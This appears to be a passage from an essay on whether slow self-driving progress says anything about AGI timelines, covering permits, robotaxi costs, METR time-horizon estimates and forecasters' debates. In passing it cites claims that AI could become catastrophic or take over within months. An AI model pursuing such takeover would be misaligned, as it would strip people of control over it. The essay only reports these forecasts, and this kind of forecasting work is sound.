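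Trucks are a stronger example of delay by law. FreightWaves' *California's long wait for autonomous trucks may soon end* reports that California's rules prohibited driverless heavy trucks until 2026, and that labour groups had repeatedly supported bills to restrict or ban them. Better software could not have made these trucks legal there. KGO-TV's *Driverless cars can now get citations* (2026) reports that the state's new rules allow companies to begin testing.

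But Aurora was already allowed to run driverless trucks in Texas, where the truck's manufacturer wanted an observer back in the cab. California's ban explains why there were no driverless trucks in that state, but not why there were so few in the rest of the country.

### The cost of cars and new cities

Waymo prepares for each new city with trials on closed courses, followed by phased tests on public roads (Paoletto, 2026, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*). It may then admit riders gradually, as it did for about six months in Dallas. Preparation also includes ordinary business, such as finding depots and hiring staff. But the testing partly reflects limited capability, because a system that could drive anywhere would need much less of it.

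The cost of the cars is a more purely commercial obstacle. If a robotaxi cost $150,000, an invented figure, and drove 70,000 miles a year for four years, the car would cost 54 cents a mile, well below the $1.33 a mile for a human driver. A private owner driving 13,500 miles a year would take more than 20 years to cover the same distance and wouldn't save a driver's wages. Companies would therefore probably sell driverless rides before driverless cars even if both were equally easy to build.

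A tenth of all American driving would require about 4.6 million robotaxis at that mileage, roughly a thousand times as many as Waymo has. At $150,000 each, they would cost almost $700 billion. Even with perfect driving software, companies would have to build and pay for those cars.

Even if every state granted every permit tomorrow, Waymo's cars would still enter closed lanes and need remote help about once every 200 miles. Legal and commercial obstacles are therefore a good explanation for why robotaxis do such a tiny share of driving, but not for why no car can drive everywhere, which is what matters to Brooks's and Bouchard's arguments.

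### Dangerous AI may not need a permit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher known for warning that advanced AI could kill everyone, argued in a 2021 written debate with Christiano that AI could become catastrophic before ordinary people could buy a self-driving car. His reason was that carmakers need legal approval to sell such a car, while an AI system can be dangerous without anyone's approval. If he is right, the fact that people can't yet buy self-driving cars doesn't show that catastrophic AI is far off.

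Christiano expected AI to cause large increases in economic output before it became extremely powerful, because somewhat weaker systems should already be doing valuable work. On this view, if AI has changed little outside the laboratory, catastrophe is probably not imminent.

Yudkowsky and Christiano chose the International Mathematical Olympiad as a test of their disagreement. Yudkowsky put the chance that AI would be capable of winning a gold medal there by the end of 2025 at 16% or more. Christiano began at 4% and moved to about 8%. AI reached gold-medal level in 2025, which favours Yudkowsky by a likelihood ratio of about two. But Christiano had also said that a gold medal could come well before any massive economic impact, so the result is weak evidence about whether economic warning signs will come first.

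The history of permits only partly supports Yudkowsky's argument. Approval does delay self-driving cars, but Waymo's longest wait for permission to charge fares was about nine months, while the technology took more than a decade to develop. If AI becomes catastrophic before people can buy a self-driving car, the main reason will probably be that dangerous abilities were easier to develop than dependable driving. Yudkowsky's point about approval can't show that those abilities are easier to develop.

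### Slow adoption and use inside AI companies

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI adoption to take decades. *AI as Normal Technology* treats inventing a method, turning it into products and getting people to use them as separate processes, each with its own pace. In a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan predicts that AI's effect on the rest of the world will be gradual "no matter what happens inside AI companies". One reason is that jobs consist of many tasks, and when AI takes over some of them, employers tend to redefine the job around the rest.

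Robotaxis fit this account quite well. Six years after Waymo opened its driverless service, they still do very little of the country's driving, and automating the driver's main task has created new work for remote staff.

Cotra thinks this answers the wrong question. The timing of AI's first explosive consequences depends on the least cautious adopters, even if the most cautious, perhaps in medicine or law, delay the replacement of the last human worker. An AI company can use a new model for its own research without waiting for hospitals or taxi regulators, and people who want to use AI to cause harm won't wait for permission either.

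Cotra fears that companies will apply AI almost entirely to building better AI. If they do, its effects on everyone else would be "back-loaded", staying small for a while and then growing suddenly. The transition could take only a few years, too little time for governments to respond well. Adoption in taxis and hospitals would look slow almost until the end.

Narayanan agreed that he would change his mind about much of the disagreement if AI companies were letting their systems lead teams, make purchasing decisions and move large sums of money. He also supported requiring companies to disclose more about how they use AI internally. As of December 2026, the evidence is mixed. OpenAI's agents do a good deal of its research, but the company says people still set its priorities.

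Companies in Cotra's scenario would still need some customers, because research on frontier models requires a lot of computing power and someone has to pay for it. If adoption were so slow that revenue disappointed investors, companies might have to cut back on research. Slow adoption could also delay capability directly if Narayanan is right that AI needs feedback from real organisations to become reliable.

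Those links are indirect, so slow deployment should matter most in forecasts of economic change. Someone predicting when American growth will exceed 5% a year has good reason to consider how long it takes to build a fleet, start service in a city and get a permit. Most of that is irrelevant to predicting when AI will be able to do an AI researcher's job. For Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, the legal record is relevant mainly to their estimate of a 70% chance that regulation won't derail AGI by 2043. A nine-month wait for a permit would hardly matter over 20 years, but a ban like California's on self-driving trucks could matter a great deal if many countries adopted it.

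## Can fast general progress overtake slow progress in driving?

Fast general progress can overtake slow progress in driving if recent rates of improvement continue. In a 2025 comparison, AI's abilities in software and reasoning doubled every two to six months, while those of Tesla's driving system took about 20 months to double. At those rates, general AI could start much further from its goal than self-driving cars are from theirs and still reach it first. But the figure for driving comes from poor data, and most of the other figures come from tests that are easier than real work.

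### What a time horizon is

These doublings are of the time horizon, the length of task that an AI system completes half the time. To measure it, METR pays professionals, who have about five years' experience on average, to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits a curve to their results:

chance of success = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−β × log₂(h ÷ t)))

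Here *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the agent's time horizon, and β is how sharply the agent's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. On METR's software tasks β is about 0.6, so an agent with a two-hour horizon would have a 65% chance of completing a one-hour task and a 35% chance of completing a four-hour one.

The horizon describes how hard a task is, and an agent that succeeds usually finishes several times faster than a person. The people METR pays are new to each task, so an eight-hour horizon means work that a new hire could do in a day and an experienced employee might do much faster. A long task must also be a single connected piece of work, so METR would count a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times.

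The longest horizon of a public model rose from about an hour in March 2025 to the 27 hours that Kinniment and colleagues found in November 2026. Their doubling time of 3.6 months amounts to tenfold growth a year. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, had already found tenfold annual growth, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once companies were using a sizeable part of their computing power for reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scored attempts. METR's November estimate does not show that slowdown.

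Individual horizon estimates are less certain than the trend. The rise from METR's early-2026 estimate of about 12 hours to 27 hours in November should not be read as a doubling in eight months, because the two estimates used different sets of tasks. The best models had nearly exhausted the older set, and METR warned that it could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. The November set includes new, harder tasks.

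In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis while allowing for uncertainty in the human times. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but a systematic error in the human times could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. At 3.6 months per doubling, an error of that size would shift a forecast by only about four months.

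### Putting driving on the same scale

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* estimated time horizons for nine existing benchmarks and for Tesla's driving software. On software problems, science questions and contest mathematics, the best models had horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more, which were doubling every two to six months. For agents operating a computer by clicking and typing, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew about as fast, so this skill was roughly two years behind. The horizon of Tesla's system doubled about every 20 months. METR found no domain where progress was clearly slower than exponential.

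A drive has no expert completion time, so METR needed another method for cars. It took the average distance between disengagements from a website that combines surveys of Tesla owners with data from two tracking apps. METR left out software versions with few miles, gave city and highway miles equal weight, and converted distance to time by assuming 30 miles an hour in cities and 60 on highways. It counted an hour without a disengagement as success at an hour-long task.

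The last step turns an average into a 50% horizon. If disengagements happen at a constant rate, with an average of *k* hours between them, then

chance of driving *t* hours without one = e^(−t ÷ k)

This falls to 50% when *t* = *k* × ln 2, or about 0.69*k*. For example, a car that averaged 400 miles between disengagements, with half of those miles in cities, would take ten hours to drive that far and have a horizon of 6.9 hours. Multiplying by ln 2 shortens every horizon by the same proportion, so it doesn't change the doubling time.

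The owners' reports are a bigger problem. People may switch the system on only where they expect it to cope, which makes it look better than it is. If they try it on harder roads as it improves, the data will also understate its progress. As in the reports that California used to collect, a nervous driver taking over as a precaution counts the same as a real failure.

An even bigger weakness, according to METR, is the absence of Waymo, which is probably far ahead of Tesla but does not publish the data the method needs. The 20-month figure therefore comes from one company, whose cars had small onboard computers, and may be a poor guide to the best driving systems.

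Waymo's cars in California average 206 miles between requests for remote help. A rough conversion at 15 miles an hour gives a horizon of about nine and a half hours. If only injury crashes count as failures, the same calculation gives about 69,000 hours, or nearly eight years of nonstop driving.

There is also reason to think that driving improves faster than METR estimates. One more nine of reliability takes 3.3 doublings, or five and a half years at METR's estimate of 20 months per doubling. Karpathy recalls gaining two or three nines in five years at Tesla, which works out to a doubling every six to nine months. Tesla claims that its newest version needs 25 times fewer critical interventions, which would be more than four and a half doublings, or nearly eight years of progress at METR's rate. Neither figure is solid enough to replace METR's estimate, but both suggest that 20 months is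 too long.

Driving horizons mainly measure dependability, while software horizons also measure how difficult a problem the system can solve. A ten-hour drive is more like many short tasks in a row than one long task, since a driver who handles the first junction well faces much the same task at the next. A ten-hour programming task, by contrast, may require the programmer to keep a whole design in mind and recover from early mistakes.

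### Working out the lag

With a steady doubling time, the wait for a given improvement is

time needed = doubling time × log₂(improvement needed)

A thousandfold improvement is about ten doublings. The table shows how long that would take at METR's rate for Tesla, at a rate in the middle of Karpathy's range, and at METR's latest rate for general AI.

| Improvement needed | 20 months per doubling | 7.5 months | 3.6 months |
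|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 5.5 years | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 100 times | 11 years | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 times | 17 years | 6.2 years | 3 years |

Suppose that cars must become ten times more reliable before they can drive everywhere, and that general AI needs a horizon a thousand times longer before it counts as AGI. If the cars' reliability doubles every 20 months and the AI's horizon doubles every 3.6 months, AGI arrives in three years and the cars in five and a half, even though the cars started a hundred times closer to their goal. At these rates, AGI would arrive first as long as it required less than about a 360,000-fold improvement.

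Self-driving could also arrive before AGI without giving much warning of it. If general AI were still a hundred times short of its goal when cars could drive everywhere, AGI would be only two years away. People would see machines drive but fail at most long projects, and might reasonably conclude that AGI was decades off. Bouchard rated a scenario like this moderately plausible. Brooks's inequality would hold, but forecasters would learn almost nothing from it.

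The result depends heavily on both rates. If driving improves at Karpathy's pace, the cars in the example arrive after about two years, before AGI. If general AI slows to its old rate of threefold a year, a thousandfold improvement takes more than six years, and the cars again arrive first.

Doublings may not be equal steps either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks that take two minutes, but above 30 minutes difficulty rose steadily with length. Going from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. The best models had passed 30 minutes by March 2025, so this easy stretch could have inflated earlier growth but not most of the growth since.

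Lewis (2026) makes a more basic objection in *General capability*, arguing that AI capability has no scale on which each extra unit always means the same amount of improvement, as a degree does for temperature. We would need such a scale to say that AI is improving exponentially. Without one, it is risky to treat a doubling in driving and a doubling in software as equivalent, although a forecaster can still ask when AI will reach a particular level in each.

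Nobody knows how long a time horizon AGI would require. A horizon a thousand times longer than 27 hours would cover tasks that take one person about 13 working years. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, say they don't know which horizon would let a company replace its programmers, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. They now prefer to extrapolate how much AI speeds up programmers' work.

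### Is driving an outlier or a warning?

Driving may be an unusual case among the domains METR compared, slowed by small computers and the need to drive real miles. If so, a forecaster interested in AI research can mostly ignore it. Driving may instead be an example of the slow skills that will determine when AI can do everything. METR says the date of full automation will probably depend on progress in the last skills to be automated.

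The benchmarks cover too narrow a range of work to rule out other skills that improve slowly. METR notes that the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States are management and nursing, and that the benchmarks mostly leave out the key skills of both. METR also had too few domains where AI performed badly to tell whether weak skills catch up or stagnate. Operating a computer is an encouraging case because horizons there were very short but grew at the usual rate, so the skill should stay about two years behind. A skill whose horizons were short and also grew slowly would fall further behind every year.

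Driving was also the only domain that METR measured in everyday use. The slow trend could therefore come from driving itself or from the difference between a test and the real world. METR expects benchmark tasks to be easier than real ones because they are cheap to run and score, which lets companies train models on similar tasks. Benchmark designers may also choose skills that AI is about to learn.

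A gap between tests and real work matters much less if it stays the same size than if it grows. Naam calculates that the 80%-success time horizon extrapolated from METR's results is 33 times the horizon for real work inside OpenAI, for the same models. If that factor stayed constant, real work would lag the tests by about five doublings, or 18 months. If real work improves more slowly than test results, the lag keeps growing and the three-year calculation fails.

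Naam thinks the gap is growing. OpenAI's internal horizon rose much more slowly between June and October 2026 than the forecasts implied. Four months is a short time, and researchers may give agents harder jobs as the agents improve, just as Tesla owners may try harder roads. But if Naam is right, office work is more like driving than the benchmarks suggest.

Other recent tests also found a gap. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Kelly Hong (2026) at Epoch AI gave six models tasks from the organisation's own work. None met Epoch's standard for an employee, including the two that ranked highest on Epoch's index of AI capability.

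AI research could also depend on a skill that AI learns slowly. Reinforcement learning has driven progress in coding and mathematics, where software can check an answer, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives choosing a new research direction as an example. If AI learns that kind of judgement as slowly as cars have learned to drive, people will remain in charge of research for a long time, even if agents write all the code. The driving data contain no information about this kind of judgement, so we can't use them to predict whether that will happen.

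### Twelve years is a long time

In December 2023, Steven Byrnes replied to Bouchard that twelve years can remake the field, citing how primitive AI had been in 2011. Someone extrapolating from the AI of 2011 would have missed nearly everything that mattered by 2023. Researchers in 2011 considered a neural network with ten layers and 60 million parameters enormous. Transformers, the design behind today's language models, did not exist, and programs that could recognise simple objects in pictures were still something of a joke.

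Events since then support Byrnes's view of the speed of change. Tesla's latest driving model has about ten billion parameters, more than 160 times as many as a network that seemed huge in 2011. It runs on a computer inside a car.

But developers of self-driving cars worked through the same twelve years with the new neural networks, better chips and a great deal of money, and by the end of 2023 no car could drive everywhere. A field can change completely without solving a particular problem. Byrnes's argument is a good reason not to rule out AGI by 2035, but it isn't a reason to expect AGI by then.

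Steve Newman, a software engineer who writes about AI, argues that the difficulty of a hard problem becomes clear only gradually. In driving, for example, developers first had to keep the car in its lane. Once they could do that, the main obstacles became situations like interpreting a police officer's gesture or handling a half-closed ramp. If AGI is similar, today's list of missing abilities is too short, because some obstacles will appear only after AI has overcome the current ones.

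Kokotajlo and Erdil argued about a version of this in *AI Timelines*, a written dialogue from 2023 that also included Cotra. Erdil thought that Kokotajlo's forecast left too little room for Hofstadter's law, a joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you take Hofstadter's law into account. Kokotajlo answered that the law is a poor guide to trends. In his view, nobody should halve the rate of a decades-long, steady trend in computer chips to allow for unexpected problems, since chipmakers had them all along and the trend already reflects that.

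Kokotajlo is right about the rate of progress. Time horizons have also grown through failed experiments and delayed products. But the trend doesn't show how much more progress is needed. In 2014, an optimist could have correctly measured how fast Google's cars were improving while badly underestimating how reliable a driverless taxi had to be. Newman's point therefore applies mainly to how long a horizon AGI requires. If that horizon were a thousand times longer than expected, AGI would arrive three years late at the current pace. The same mistake about cars would mean a 17-year delay at METR's rate for Tesla.

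### How forecasters weigh the evidence

*AI Timelines* gives forecasts of when AI will be able to replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Driving is not a remote job, so self-driving cars could matter to these forecasts only as evidence. Kokotajlo's median was four years away, Cotra's 13 and Erdil's 40.

Cotra gave some weight to the slow progress of self-driving cars. She recalled that five or ten years earlier, computer vision had seemed good enough for driving except in rare or deliberately confusing situations. Handling those situations took larger models and much more work. She expected something similar with language models, which could fail on strange inputs and were much slower than people to learn from a few examples. Christiano's lost bets also made her wary of Kokotajlo's reasoning. She thought that seeing how something could be done is a poor guide to how soon it will happen.

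Kokotajlo partly agreed. He had underestimated how long companies would take to turn new abilities into products, and called this a case of the planning fallacy, the tendency to expect plans to go smoothly. He thought this slowness would delay AGI by a few years, but not decades. On reliability, he thought agents didn't need to avoid every mistake if they could notice mistakes and recover.

Erdil relied less on any single comparison. He gave a 50% chance that forecasts based on computing power had captured most of what mattered, in which case his forecast would be close to Cotra's. If they had missed something important, he saw no other clear route to AGI and expected it to take much longer. His median was therefore 40 years away, even though he took the rapid trend seriously.

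Their later statements use different milestones, so the table does not show changes to a single forecast.

| Forecaster | Position in 2023 | Later position |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | Remote jobs automatable by about 2027 | An AI better than the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027 (November 2026) |
| Cotra | Remote jobs automatable by about 2036 | Her forecast of AI's software abilities in 2026 was much too conservative (March 2026) |
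| Erdil | Remote jobs automatable by about 2063 | American growth above 5% a year in 2055 to 2060 (while at Epoch AI) |
| Christiano | 30% chance of transformative AI by July 2033 | AI could take over within 6 to 12 months (November 2026) |

Cotra has since joined METR. In January 2026 she predicted that the longest time horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, with a likely range of 15 to 40 hours. By March, when a new model reached about 12 hours, she already thought this forecast was too low (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). METR's November figure of 27 hours is close to her original forecast, but the tasks had changed, so it is a poor test of that forecast.

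Kokotajlo's dates have moved in both directions. Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) report in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that Kokotajlo moved his median for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028, mainly because time horizons had grown rapidly. He also lowered the horizon he thought necessary, at 80% reliability, from three years to one. If horizons doubled every four months, as he estimated, the best models would not reach one year until about mid-2029, so his mid-2028 date assumes that progress will speed up.

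The largest recent change followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate, and considered anything from 1.3 to three times plausible. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) explain how this changed the forecasts of the AI Futures Project, the group Kokotajlo belongs to. They translate METR's estimate into a 1.7-fold speed-up due to AI. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026 was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. All of them now think that, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By "superhuman AI researcher" they mean AI so good that a company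 would rather lose all its human researchers than do without it. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

Simple extrapolations give dates from July 2027 to mid-2028, and the group's full model, adjusted to match METR's estimate, gives a median of February 2027. These dates are similar, but several of the methods start from the same acceleration, so they don't independently confirm each other. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to interpret it. Lifland and colleagues have not worked out why their previous model was so wrong, which is a reason for caution about its replacement.

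Christiano's change of mind is the most relevant to cars because he lost a dozen bets on self-driving cars. He called the lesson a small one, and now has some of the shortest timelines of anyone who has written about it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that Christiano expects very rapid progress soon and wants AI companies to pause until they have much better safety and security, and that Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Many forecasters disagree with Christiano. The median expert on FRI's panel expected AGI around 2050, assuming it arrives this century, but the panel answered in June 2026, before METR's assessment.

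### Would AI researchers finish driving?

AI that could do research would probably speed up self-driving too, but by less than it speeds up work on a computer. How much depends on the share of development time that AI can shorten. If it makes a share *s* of the work *k* times faster and leaves the rest unchanged, then

overall speed-up = 1 ÷ ((1 − *s*) + *s* ÷ *k*)

Suppose self-driving cars are 17 years from their goal at the old pace, and AI makes research and programming ten times faster. If research and programming take up half of the development time, development becomes 1.8 times faster overall and the wait falls to about nine years. If they take up nine-tenths, it falls to about three. The rest of the time goes to road testing, building cars and waiting for rare events, which better simulators could reduce but have not yet replaced.

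A tenfold speed-up may also be hard to achieve. In *AI Timelines*, Kokotajlo guessed that OpenAI, where he then worked, could do research about ten times faster with an AI engineer that thought at ten times human speed. Oliver Habryka, who hosted the dialogue, asked how much extra engineers would help if computing power was the main constraint. Cotra expected a tenfold speed-up eventually, but only after companies had reorganised their work around the new systems. Three years later, METR estimated that the pace at Anthropic had doubled. That is closer to what Cotra described, though the AI of 2026 may not yet match the engineer Kokotajlo imagined.

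Companies would also have to choose to work on cars. If AI could do the work of researchers in 2027, they might use it mainly to build better AI and leave self-driving for later. Chris Leong, another of Bouchard's readers, wrote in 2023 that short timelines nearly always depend on this kind of self-reinforcing loop. Leong saw no strong reason to think the lack of self-driving cars meant the loop would fail, and AI can indeed improve AI software without being able to drive.

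AI might take over one part of driving sooner. The Waymo employees who answer queries from stuck cars work fully remotely, and the 2023 forecasts were about exactly this kind of work. An AI that could do their job would remove the need for people in much of the everyday service, even if the car's own software had not improved. It would have to judge odd scenes from camera images at least as well as the staff do, and somebody would still have to collect the cars it could not get moving. The cars would also still need its help outside today's service areas, where a lost signal could leave them stranded.
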